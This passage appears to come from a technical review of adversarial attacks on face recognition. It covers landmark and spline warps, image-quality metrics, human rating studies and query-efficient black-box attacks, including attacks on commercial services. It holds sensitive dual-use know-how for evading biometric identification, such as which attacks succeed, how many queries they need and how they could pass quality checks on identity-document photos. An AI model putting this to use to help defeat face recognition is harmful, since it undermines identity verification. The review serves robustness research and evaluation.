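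A stronger penalty would limit the damage, but Dabouei and colleagues point out that it would also weaken the attack, because FLM can move only 68 points.

### Moving whole features

Their second attack, grouped fast landmark manipulation (GFLM), moves the landmarks in five groups: 17 on the jaw, 11 on each eye with its eyebrow, 9 on the nose and 20 on the mouth. It can only shift each group as a whole and scale its width and height. Dabouei and colleagues left out rotation because a face with a rotated nose or mouth does not look natural.

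The attack computes the free displacements $f$ as before, and then finds the change of scale and the shift that come closest to them. The horizontal and vertical directions work separately, so one direction is enough for the derivation. Let a group have $n$ landmarks at positions $p_j$ with average $\bar{p}$, and let $d_j = p_j - \bar{p}$ be the distance of each from the centre. GFLM allows only new positions of the form

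$$p_j^{adv} = \alpha d_j + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale and $\beta$ is the new centre. The free attack would have put the landmark at $p_j + f_j$. Least squares chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the sum of the squared differences:

$$E = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (\alpha d_j + \beta - p_j - f_j)^2$$

The minimum lies where the derivatives of $E$ with respect to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero. The distances $d_j$ add up to zero, which removes most of the terms and leaves

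$$\beta = \bar{p} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} f_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_j d_j (p_j + f_j)}{\sum_j d_j^2} = 1 + \frac{\sum_j d_j f_j}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

The centre moves by the landmarks' average displacement. The scale grows if the landmarks tend to move away from the centre and shrinks if they tend to move towards it.

For example, a feature with landmarks at 40, 50 and 60 has its centre at 50. The distances from the centre are $-10$, 0 and 10, and their squares add up to 200. If the free displacements are +3, 0 and +3, their average is 2, so the new centre is 52. The sum $\sum d_j f_j$ is $-30 + 0 + 30 = 0$, so the scale stays at 1. FLM would put the landmarks at 43, 50 and 63, making the left half of the feature 7 pixels wide and the right half 13. GFLM puts them at 42, 52 and 62, which shifts the whole feature by 2 pixels.

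With displacements of $-2$, 0 and +2, the average is zero and the centre stays at 50. The sum is now $20 + 0 + 20 = 40$, so the scale is $1 + 40/200 = 1.2$. The landmarks go to 38, 50 and 62, where FLM would also have put them, because these displacements already widen the feature evenly. Displacements of +3, $-6$ and +3 have an average of zero and produce no net widening or narrowing, so GFLM discards them and the feature doesn't move.

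Two landmarks that start at the same place in a group also end at the same place, so the upper and lower lips can no longer cross. Each of the five groups has two scales and two shifts, which makes 20 numbers in total. Dabouei and colleagues also gave both eyes the same two scales and the same vertical position, which leaves 17 numbers, compared with 136 for FLM.

They then set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the penalty on displacement, arguing that the grouping already preserves the structure of the face. The grouping does keep the nose looking like a nose, but it doesn't stop the nose from doubling in size or sliding towards the mouth. In practice the attack usually succeeds after a few updates, before a feature has moved or grown much.

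### Results on CASIA-WebFace

Dabouei and colleagues attacked the same FaceNet model as in their experiment on facial geometry, again with photographs from CASIA-WebFace. When all the landmarks could move, FLM succeeded on 99.86% of the images, GFLM on 99.96%, and their run of stAdv on 99.18%. FLM needed 2.8 updates on average and GFLM 5.2. After the attacks, the recognizer gave the right name an average probability of about 1%.

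With all three attacks above 99%, the comparison says little about which is strongest. A second set of tests, in which the attack could use only one region of the face, separates FLM and GFLM much better:

| Region | FLM success | GFLM success | FLM updates | GFLM updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.5% | 89.4% | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Eyebrows | 61.9% | 79.5% | 9.6 | 21.1 |
| Eyes | 55.6% | 83.1% | 11.5 | 18.6 |
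| Mouth | 49.3% | 77.1% | 10.4 | 20.2 |
| Jaw | 12.5% | 49.3% | 8.7 | 37.6 |
| All | 99.86% | 99.96% | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The nose has the fewest landmarks of the five groups and the highest success rate, so the number of landmarks does not explain the ranking. The jaw's low success rate fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' conclusion that recognizers prioritize the jawline. FLM's penalty may partly explain the low rate, since it matters most when the attack can move only one region. GFLM, which has no penalty, did four times as well on the jaw.

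The experiment does not show that grouping makes the attack stronger. FLM can produce every arrangement of landmarks that GFLM can, and many more, so GFLM's advantage must come from larger displacements or from a search that gets stuck less often. Dabouei and colleagues say that the grouping lets them increase the total displacement. They changed the grouping and the penalty at the same time and did not report how far the features moved on average, so the figures do not show whether GFLM would still win if both attacks had the same limit on displacement.

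The grouping slows the attack down because opposing gradients within a group partly cancel. Suppose the gradient points right for 12 of the mouth's 20 landmarks and left for the other 8. FLM moves each landmark a full step in its own direction, while GFLM takes the average and moves the mouth only a fifth of a step to the right.

All these results concern dodging, where the attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong identity, so Kilany and Mahfouz list GFLM as a white-box attack whose goal is obfuscation. An attacker who wanted the model to output a particular identity could use a loss like stAdv's instead, but Dabouei and colleagues did not try this.

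Their test also skipped the realignment that a deployed system would probably perform, so shifting or enlarging the whole face may have contributed to the success rates.

Dabouei and colleagues printed examples of faces altered by both attacks and described the GFLM faces as natural-looking. Nobody rated the faces, and the paper gives no numerical measure of image quality. The examples support the claim that GFLM can produce a convincing face, but they don't show how often it does. The success rate of 99.96% doesn't show this either, because it counts images regardless of how natural they look.

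### Computing time and queries

Dabouei and colleagues emphasize the speed of their attacks, FLM and GFLM. On one graphics card, FLM took an average of 0.126 seconds per image and GFLM took 0.254 seconds. stAdv took 27.2 seconds, more than 200 times as long as FLM and more than 100 times as long as GFLM.

"Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces" attributes stAdv's cost to optimizing a displacement for every pixel, but FLM and GFLM also use a simpler solver, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer displacements. A single update took FLM and GFLM about 0.05 seconds each, so either could have made more than 500 updates in the time stAdv spent on one image. Alaifari and colleagues had already shown that ADef, which also displaces every pixel, could succeed in about four steps on ordinary photographs, between the figures for FLM and GFLM. Comparing FLM with ADef on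 faces would have been a fairer test of how much landmarks contribute to speed. The stronger argument for landmarks is that they allow an attack to move a facial feature, such as the nose, as a unit.

Even a 200-fold gain in speed does not affect the trade-off that Kasichainula and colleagues describe, because speed here is measured in computing time, not queries. A white-box attacker runs every update on a private copy of the recognizer and submits nothing to the target until the image is finished. FLM's 2.8 updates are therefore not comparable to 2.8 queries. Each update uses a gradient that gives 136 slopes at once, and a black-box attacker would have to estimate those slopes from the target's outputs on many images.

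### Later attacks with splines

The paper appeared in 2019 at the IEEE/CVF Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. Its most direct successors from 2025 and 2026 mostly warp things other than faces.

The closest attack is *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026), which is designed to fool networks that identify military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, built from radio echoes. It places nine control points on the image in a three-by-three grid and moves them by gradient, and a thin plate spline shifts the rest of the picture to match. Each update averages the gradient over several warped copies and mixes it with the gradients of earlier updates, which makes the direction less erratic. The central point, which sits on the vehicle, has a tighter limit on its displacement than the eight points in the background, because the networks rely heavily on the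 background and viewers pay it less attention.

Zhang and colleagues present direct optimization of the control points as new, in contrast to attacks that use spline warps only in a supporting role. However, FLM already optimized 68 landmarks directly in 2018. Zhang and colleagues do add separate limits, tight for the target and loose for the background, but these would be of little use against face recognition, where cropping removes most of the background.

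Zhang and colleagues' evaluation is more informative about image quality than that of Dabouei and colleagues. Across eight networks, their attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.1% for the best competing method. It also scored best on two standard measures of similarity to the original image, SSIM and LPIPS, but not on a third, PSNR. When they relaxed the limits on displacement, success generally rose, and so did the LPIPS distance from the original. So image quality trades off against success even when the attacker has full access to the model and the number of queries is not a factor.

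Other recent work still uses spline warps to help compute additive noise. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares ways of transforming an image during this computation so that the noise will also fool other models. Using a spline with nine control points gave a success rate below 75%, compared with 80.7% for a simple change of perspective. The paper's explanation is that the spline bends straight lines and distorts the structure of objects, which makes the gradients unreliable.

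The step from FLM to GFLM closely resembles a change in attacks on three-dimensional shapes. In *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks produced conspicuous distortions because they moved control points unrelated to the object's structure. They instead enclose the object in a coarse cage and move the cage's corners. The position of each point on the object is a weighted average of the corners' positions, so the point moves with the corners, much as a lip landmark in GFLM moves with the mouth.

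Researchers protecting people from face recognition have often avoided unrestricted changes to the shape of the face. In *Machine Pareidolia*, Le and Woo (2026) disguise a face as a chosen other person by changing its expression with a generative model, so the movements are ones that real faces make. *AEGIS* (2025), a method for three-dimensional avatars, changes only colours. The paper describes changes of shape as difficult because the face must remain anatomically plausible, without displaced or duplicated features.

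The best illustration of what this kind of warp can do to a person's appearance comes from *AutoFFS* (March 2026), in which Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues used a white-box attack to help plan facial feminization surgery. They laid a three-dimensional lattice of control points over scans of male skulls and used gradients to move the points until six classifiers all labelled the skull female. Two penalties kept the deformation smooth, and the classifiers also had to label the skull's mirror image female, which encouraged symmetry. The deformed skulls changed the answers of two classifiers not used in the optimization in 100% of cases, compared with about 71% when the team optimized against a single classifier.

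They also showed the results to people, who perceived the characteristics of the intended sex. The surgeons wanted a real change of appearance, so this counted as success, but it would count as failure in an attack on face recognition.

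## How is image quality measured, and do the measures suit warped faces?

Papers on adversarial images use the word "quality" for three properties: how close the altered image is to the original, how natural it looks on its own, and whether people still see the same person in it. An image can have one of these and lack another. A second photograph of a woman, taken a minute after the first, looks natural and shows the same person, but few of its pixels match. Visible noise makes her portrait look unnatural, but people can still recognize her easily. Smoothly reshaping her nose may keep the image natural and close to the original by most measures, yet make her look like a different person.

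Most published scores measure closeness, and researchers developed them mainly for noise, blur and compression, which leave everything in its place.

### Pixel distance

The simplest measure is the mean squared error. For an image with $N$ pixel values,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2$$

The $\ell_2$ norm of the change is $\sqrt{N \cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$, so the two measures rank alterations in the same order for images of the same size. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the same error in decibels. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, PSNR equals $-10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$, and higher values mean a closer match.

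In a row of 112 pixels from a face crop, brightness might be 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, with a sharp edge between them. Moving the edge one pixel changes a single pixel by 0.6, so the mean squared error is $0.6^2/112$, or about 0.0032. Adding or subtracting 0.01 at every pixel instead gives an error of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. The shift has 32 times the error of the noise (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels against 40), though it may be no easier to see. Noise with the same error as the shift would have to change every pixel by 0.057, about 14 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and would look like grain on smooth skin.

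Pixel distance also depends heavily on contrast. If a faint edge, from 0.2 to 0.3, moves five pixels, the error is $5 \times 0.1^2/112$, or about 0.00045, a seventh of the error for moving the sharp edge by one pixel. In soft light the side of a nose is a faint edge, while an eyelid is a sharp one. Moving the nose a long way can therefore add much less to the pixel distance than moving the eyelid slightly.

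*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation that people barely notice produces a large pixel distance, while a change with a small pixel distance can transform what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment in which none of the several measures tested matched the smallest changes that people notice.

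### SSIM, LPIPS and the size of the warp

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches of the two images. For a patch $p$ of one image and the patch $q$ in the same place in the other,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_p m_q + c_1}{m_p^2 + m_q^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2 s_{pq} + c_2}{s_p^2 + s_q^2 + c_2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean brightness of a patch, $s^2$ its variance, and $s_{pq}$ the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, keep the fractions stable when a patch is dark or flat. The final score is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

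In the row with the sharp edge, using patches of 11 pixels, SSIM is about 0.96 for the shift and 0.91 for the noise, so it ranks the two in the opposite order to the mean squared error. The noise lowers SSIM in the flat patches, where there is no pattern to mask it, while the shift leaves most patches unchanged. Shifts lower SSIM much more when the image has fine detail. If the row consists of light and dark stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark everywhere, and SSIM falls to about −0.99. The same displacement can therefore lower SSIM far more for a bearded man than for a clean-shaven one.

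LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the images inside a neural network that has learned to recognize objects. Both images pass through the network, and at each layer $l$ the program takes the normalized activations $y_l$ and $y'_l$ at every position:

$$d = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (y_l^{hw} - y_l'^{hw}) \right\|^2$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and the weights $w_l$ are trained on people's judgments of similarity. A score of zero means no difference. Each activation summarizes a neighbourhood of pixels, so a small shift should change the activation less than it changes the pixels.

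Experiments mostly support this. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) describes a test that shifted reference images 64 pixels wide and checked how well each measure still agreed with people's judgments. A two-pixel shift reduced agreement by about 18 points for a multi-scale version of SSIM, and by 3 or 7 points for LPIPS, depending on the LPIPS version. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) reports that slightly misaligning a portrait changes PSNR and SSIM considerably but LPIPS very little. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' warps of radar images scored better than other attacks on SSIM and LPIPS but not on PSNR.

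LPIPS still has trouble with movement. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), people chose which of two distorted images was closer to an original. A one-pixel shift didn't change anyone's choice, but it reversed some of the rankings given by LPIPS and multi-scale SSIM. This is compatible with the result on portraits, since a tiny change is enough to reverse a near-tie. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) tested measures based on neural networks against the smallest rotations, shifts and changes of scale that people can see, and found that none had human-like thresholds. More seriously for attack research, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) used stAdv, the per-pixel warp, to fool LPIPS itself, and the resulting images also fooled other similarity measures. An attacker who searches for a warp with a low LPIPS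 distance may therefore just find a weakness in LPIPS.

For a warp, researchers can also measure the movement directly. For example, the square root of the penalty in FLM gives the typical displacement of a landmark. Dividing by the distance between the eyes makes faces of different sizes comparable, as *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does for landmark errors. If the eyes are 36 pixels apart, a nose that has moved 3 pixels has moved 8% of that distance. This measure does not depend on contrast or texture, but it does not show whether neighbouring landmarks move together, so researchers also need a measure of unevenness, such as the smoothness penalty in stAdv. Displacement also does not show which movements people notice.

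### An attack that fixes quality in advance

Attack papers usually report image quality after the attack. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, instead set a minimum SSIM and counted the queries needed to succeed without falling below it. Their attack adds noise rather than warping the image, but the design is a good model for testing a trade-off between quality and queries.

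The task came from a 2018 competition in which attackers had to make photographs of one person match another person, the victim, chosen beforehand. There were 1,000 pairs of people and five photographs of each person. A face recognition system turned each 112 by 112 pixel crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. An attack succeeded if the embedding came within a set distance of the average of the victim's embeddings and SSIM did not drop below 0.95. Embeddings of unrelated faces are about 1.41 apart, and those of the same person are 0.90 apart on average. Gragnaniello and colleagues tried distance limits of 1.0 and 0.9.

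Their algorithm first computes how strongly each pixel value affects SSIM, which takes no queries because the attacker has both images. It excludes the third of the values with the strongest effect, picks 20 of the rest at random and changes them by one brightness step. It then submits two versions, one with the change added and one with it subtracted, and keeps whichever brings the embedding closer to the victim's. If neither helps, it draws another 20, and after 20 failed draws it accepts a change anyway so that the search can continue.

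| Attack | Success, limit 1.0 | Queries | Success, limit 0.9 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-preserving attack | 95.8% | 13,400 | 83.5% | 18,244 |
| NAttack | 64.1% | 17,798 | 35.2% | 24,066 |
| Pixel-by-pixel gradient estimate | 81.7% | 454,743 | 56.9% | 536,919 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, which makes methods that failed on the harder images look more efficient than they are. Each query also returned the full embedding, which contains far more information than a score or a hard label, so an attacker on an ordinary service should expect to need more queries.

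In a preliminary test at the looser limit, the attack succeeded 94% of the time when the algorithm chose pixels by their effect on SSIM, and 72% when it could change any pixel. Changing 40 values at a time instead of 20 cut the queries from 13,265 to 8,507, but success fell to 85% and average SSIM fell from 0.976 to 0.972.

How good the images looked is less certain. Gragnaniello and colleagues used SSIM both to guide the attack and to judge it, which favours their method. Their images scored much better than NAttack's on PIQE but worse on BRISQUE. They recommended looking at the images, but nobody rated them systematically. Distortion is visible in one of the two examples they printed, a photograph of a girl, even though its SSIM is above 0.95.

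The same minimum SSIM would mean something different for a warp, because a warp can meet it when it moves smooth skin but fall below it when it moves a beard. This matters for the adversarial morphing attack because its success rates were sorted by SSIM.

### Scores that need no original

PIQE and BRISQUE are no-reference scores, which need only the altered image. BRISQUE computes how each pixel's brightness differs from its surroundings, and a model trained on people's ratings turns these statistics into a score, where lower is better. Noise, blur and compression disturb the statistics, but a smooth warp moves patches of skin almost intact, so a face with one eye 5 pixels too low could easily score as well as the original. Gragnaniello and colleagues add that such measures are usually trained on large, high-resolution pictures and may be unreliable on small face crops.

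Biometric face-quality scores estimate how useful a photograph is for face recognition. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines an overall score and separate scores for properties such as sharpness, exposure and even lighting. The free program OFIQ is its reference implementation. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) used OFIQ to score morphs of two people. Genuine photographs averaged 57 on the overall score in one collection of portraits and 62 in another, while the new morphs averaged 85 in both. A high score is therefore not evidence that a face is genuine. The scores still matter to an attacker, because online applications for identity documents increasingly include a quality check, which could reject a warped image for blur even if nobody noticed the warp.

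### Do the scores agree with people?

Wei and colleagues compared twelve methods of altering faces to hide identity. In a small study, 22 people rated single images, without seeing the originals, on a scale from 1 (definitely edited) to 5 (definitely a real photo). They then saw each altered face beside its original and judged whether both showed the same person. A selection of the results shows how badly BRISQUE can go wrong:

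| Images | BRISQUE (lower is better) | Naturalness, 1 to 5 | Judged the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 38.4 | 3.32 | not tested |
| PGD (faint noise) | 14.9 | 3.35 | 100% |
| Adv-Makeup (make-up near the eyes) | 39.0 | 3.27 | 98% |
| TIP-IM (stronger noise) | 40.5 | 1.55 | 91% |
| DiffAM (diffusion model) | 40.8 | 1.15 | 64% |
| CIAGAN (replaced face) | 80.9 | 1.20 | 11% |

DiffAM's images had almost the same BRISQUE score as the originals, but people found them the least natural of all. The originals scored only 3.32, probably because restoration software had sharpened them. Across the twelve methods, the rank correlation with naturalness was 0.52 for BRISQUE and exactly zero for LPIPS. With so few methods, the BRISQUE correlation could be chance.

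The earlier *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives more support to LPIPS. It reports that the LPIPS distance tracked how easily people noticed several kinds of attack, including stAdv warps. That study showed people pairs of images, so it tested closeness, which LPIPS is supposed to measure. Wei and colleagues tested whether an image looks real to someone who has never seen the original, such as an official checking a passport application. For warps, the 2020 result is the best argument for using LPIPS, but only as a measure of closeness.

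*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the largest rating study, tested six attacks on photographs of objects. The attacks alter colours or redraw the image with a diffusion model. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Even the most convincing attack averaged −0.52, against +0.59 for the real images in the same session, and it fooled the target model only 8% of the time. The attack with the highest success rate, 92%, averaged −1.69. Yet it scored best on a version of the Fréchet distance, a popular measure that compares collections of images rather than each image with its original. Of 15 measures that do compare each image with its original, a learned score called TOPIQ matched people's ratings best, but its rank correlation with them was at most 0.46 for any attack and close to zero for some.

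One of the six attacks, cAdv, had done well in an earlier study by its developers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports that people shown an original and an altered image for three seconds judged the altered one more realistic 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *SCOOTER* the same attack averaged −1.67. Fazlija and colleagues used a target model hardened against noise, which probably forced the attack to make larger changes, and their raters had no time limit. A good rating therefore applies only to an attack at a particular strength against a particular model. The same caution applies to the 47% reported for stAdv, which comes from everyday photographs and two-second viewings.

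A result near 50% also doesn't prove that people see no difference, because a small or careless sample can produce it too. *SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, in which researchers set the largest tolerable difference in advance (here 0.2 points on the five-point scale) and must show that the real difference is smaller. All six attacks failed this test.

### Does the image still show the same person?

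A dodging success is meaningless if the warp makes the face look like someone else's, and none of the closeness scores rules this out. Slimming the jaw or lengthening the nose can change the features people use to tell faces apart, but barely affect pixel distance or SSIM when the warp moves faint edges and smooth skin.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Its attack uses an image generator to change a face's apparent age, pose, lighting or width, and a parameter $\beta$ limits the size of the edit. In the study, 181 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They answered correctly about 85% of the time when neither photograph had been altered. They recognized the person in 65% of the altered pairs at $\beta = 1$, and in 33% at $\beta = 3$, the largest edit.

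At $\beta = 3$ one of the recognizers still matched about 40% of the pairs in a standard test collection. The comparison with people is rough because they saw different pairs, but it suggests that the recognizer did no worse than they did. The attack's 60% success rate at that strength is hardly a failure of face recognition. Shapira and colleagues capped $\beta$ at 3 because of the human results, which seems generous when two thirds of the answers were already "different". These edits are not landmark warps, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to landmark warps. But a landmark warp also changes the shape of the face, so it needs the same test.

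When viewers see an altered image next to its original, as in the study by Wei and colleagues, the matching hair, clothes and background will encourage them to say that both show the same person. A stricter test shows the altered image beside a different photograph of the person, and mixes in pairs of different people to catch viewers who always say "same". Identity and visual quality also need separate questions. In *3D FaceShell* (2026), 13 people ranked four ways of altering a face on both. AttackVLM ranked above M-Attack at preserving identity but slightly below it on visual quality.

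### What a fair report would contain

The basic measure of a warp is how far the landmarks move, both typically and at most, as a share of the distance between the eyes. Researchers should compute it after removing any shift, rotation or change of scale of the whole face, because alignment cancels those. They should also report a measure of how uneven the warp is and say whether it folds the image anywhere. LPIPS is a reasonable measure of closeness to the original image if researchers name the version they used, and SSIM is useful mainly for comparison with older papers. Both are easier to interpret next to a control, such as a random warp of the same size or a one-pixel shift.

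Human viewers are needed to judge whether a warped face looks natural and whether it still looks like the same person. To measure naturalness, viewers should rate single images, with untouched photographs mixed in. Identity should be tested separately by having viewers match the warped faces with other photographs of the same people. This is affordable, as Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of rating one attack at about £215.

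A study should then combine the results for each image, including failed attacks, and report the number of queries for each. Suppose an attack fools the recognizer on 90 of 100 photographs, viewers still recognize the person in 70 of those 90, and 50 of those 70 look natural. The attack's success rate is 50%, and its query count should include the queries used on the other 50 photographs.

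## Why does a cleaner image usually take more queries?

An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers cannot calculate which small change will fool the recognizer. The attacker therefore usually starts with an image that already fools it, however bad it looks, and gradually cleans it up while checking that it still works. Every check uses a query, so the number of queries allowed limits how clean the image can get. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that add noise, but the same reasoning applies to any kind of alteration.

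### Starting from an image that already works

Dong and colleagues write the hard-label problem as a minimization. Given an original photograph $x$, the attacker looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} D(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(f(x')) = 1$$

Here $f(x')$ is the recognizer's decision, $C$ equals 1 when that decision is the one the attacker wants, and $D$ is the $\ell_2$ distance between the two images.

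A dodging search starts from random noise, which the recognizer does not match to the person. An impersonation search starts from a photograph of the victim, whom the attacker has chosen beforehand. Both images already produce the decision the attacker wants, but they look nothing like the original photograph. The search then moves the image closer to the original while keeping that decision. It does not start from the original because almost every small random change there leaves the decision unchanged, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from the answers.

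The first improvement in image quality takes few queries. The attacker mixes the starting image with the original in equal parts and submits the result. If the mixture still fools the system, the next one contains more of the original. If it fails, the next one contains less. Ten such queries locate the point on the straight line between the two images where the system's decision changes, to within a thousandth of the line's length.

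That point is on the decision boundary, the surface that separates images that get one answer from images that get the other. It is rarely the boundary point closest to the original, and the image there usually looks poor. Finding a closer point means moving along the boundary, which takes most of the queries. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, ran attacks of this kind on Face++, an online face comparison service, with a man's photograph as the starting image and a woman's as the original. An earlier attack, HopSkipJump, was still producing faces with two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries because it had not yet removed all traces of the man's face.

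### Why blind steps rarely help

Suppose the attacker adds random noise $z$ to the current image $\tilde{x}$, which is a distance $d$ from the original. Each of the $n$ values in $z$ has a typical size of $\sigma$. The new image is closer to the original only if

$$2(\tilde{x} - x)\cdot z + \|z\|^2 < 0$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is always positive and is about $n\sigma^2$. The other term is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is $2\sigma d$, regardless of $n$. When $n$ is large, the positive term almost always outweighs the other. Geometrically, a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction of the original, and a step at right angles increases the distance to the original.

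Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of a successful step is at most

$$P \le \frac{4\,\lambda_{max}\, d^2}{\sigma^2 \lambda_{min}^2\, n^2}$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the noise's covariance matrix. Both equal 1 if the noise is equally strong in every direction. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, $n$ is 37,632. With $\sigma = d/100$, the setting in their experiments, the limit is about 1 in 35,000. The true chance is far smaller, since the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is very loose for normally distributed noise.

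Their estimate that a single successful step takes on the order of $n^2$ attempts is too pessimistic, because it holds $\sigma$ fixed. At $\sigma = d/100$ the noise is almost twice as long as the distance to the original, so it is bound to overshoot. An attacker can take shorter steps. With the best step length, about 27% of random steps bring the image closer to the original, but each shortens the distance so little that halving it takes about $3.4n$ queries. That is roughly 129,000 for the colour crop and fewer than 500 for a search over 136 landmark coordinates, even if the recognizer never rejects a step. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to $n$, which still rules out blind search over pixels on most query budgets.

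### How the evolutionary attack searches

The attack that Dong and colleagues built avoids most of this waste. In each round the program draws random values on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points with three colours, or 6,075 numbers. It keeps a twentieth of them, sets the rest to zero, and enlarges the grid to full size by bilinear interpolation, so the noise forms soft blotches. Then it adds

$$\mu\,(x - \tilde{x})$$

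which moves every pixel slightly towards the original. It submits the result and keeps it if the image is closer than before and still fools the recognizer. Otherwise it goes back to the previous image.

The program also learns from its successes. After each one it updates a running record $p$ of the steps that worked, and from that the variance $c_i$ of the noise at each grid value:

$$p \leftarrow 0.99\,p + 0.14\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow 0.999\,c_i + 0.001\,p_i^2$$

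If successful steps keep changing a grid value in the same direction, its $c_i$ grows. The program then adds more noise to that value and selects it more often. This is a simplified form of covariance matrix adaptation, a standard technique in evolutionary optimization.

The program has to keep adjusting $\mu$, the strength of the pull, because too strong a pull sends the image back across the boundary and wastes the query, while too weak a pull hardly improves the image. It multiplies $\mu$ by $e^{P - 1/5}$, where $P$ is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, so the pull strengthens whenever more than a fifth of them succeed.

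In tests with parts of the method switched off, reducing the number of dimensions helped more than learning and selection combined. In dodging attacks on an ArcFace model with 10,000 queries, a version without learning or selection left a mean squared error of $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Adding both lowered it to $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The full attack, which also searches the coarse grid instead of all the pixels, lowered it to $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

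### What more queries buy

The attacker can stop this search at any time and use the best image so far, so one run gives the image quality for every number of queries. The table shows averages for dodging attacks on ArcFace over 500 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of news pictures. The error figures use a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The typical change is the square root of the error, converted to the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file.

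| Queries | Evolutionary attack, error | Typical change | Boundary attack, error | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | 13.5 | $2.4 \times 10^{-2}$ | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3.1 | $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.8 | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.0 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.2 |

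The boundary attack is an older method that walks randomly along the decision boundary. After 5,000 queries its error was about 100 times that of the evolutionary attack, but after 100,000 it was only 1.4 times as large. The two methods therefore differ mostly in how quickly they reach a good image. A study that uses a weak search algorithm and few queries will report worse images than a better algorithm would have produced with the same number of queries.

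Extra queries soon bring smaller improvements. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries cut the evolutionary attack's error by a factor of 19. The next 5,000 queries cut it by a factor of 3. Cutting it by a factor of 3 again took another 90,000 queries, which reduced the typical change from 1.8 brightness steps to 1.0.

*SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, helps to explain this with geometry. Suppose the boundary crosses a flat slice of image space in a straight line, and the slice contains the original and the current image, a distance $d$ apart. If the direction from the original to the current image is at an angle $\psi$ to the shortest route to that line, the closest adversarial image in the slice is at distance $d \cos\psi$ from the original. An angle of 60 degrees lets the attacker halve the distance, while one of 10 degrees saves only 1.5%. As the image approaches the closest point on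 the boundary, the remaining angles shrink, and each further search reduces the distance by less.

The search also can't improve the image indefinitely, because no image closer to the original than the nearest point on the decision boundary fools the recognizer. To see how close their attack came to this limit, Dong and colleagues attacked another model, CosFace, with PGD, a common white-box method. For dodging, PGD left an error of $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, against $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for the evolutionary attack after 100,000 queries. PGD does not necessarily find the closest image either, but the comparison suggests that having only hard labels does not greatly limit an attacker who can make an almost unlimited number of queries.

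For a human viewer, the trade-off may end much sooner. Dong and colleagues remark that 2,000 queries are enough for images that look the same as the original, but they base this on a few printed examples, which nobody rated. Average results from a later study make the claim doubtful. In *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reran the attack with slightly different settings, and after 2,000 queries the noise had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 7.17, or a typical change of about 9 brightness steps. That would probably show on smooth skin. At 5,000 queries the typical change was below 4 steps, so a few thousand queries is a safer estimate.

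Attacking a commercial system may also take more queries than these experiments suggest. In the test on Tencent's service, ten impersonation attacks of 10,000 queries each left an average error of $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The same attack on ArcFace in the laboratory reached a slightly lower error after 1,000 queries.

These error figures do not carry over to warps, because mean squared error greatly overstates small movements of sharp edges. However, the curve could well have a similar shape, since the search problem is the same.

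### Searching fewer numbers

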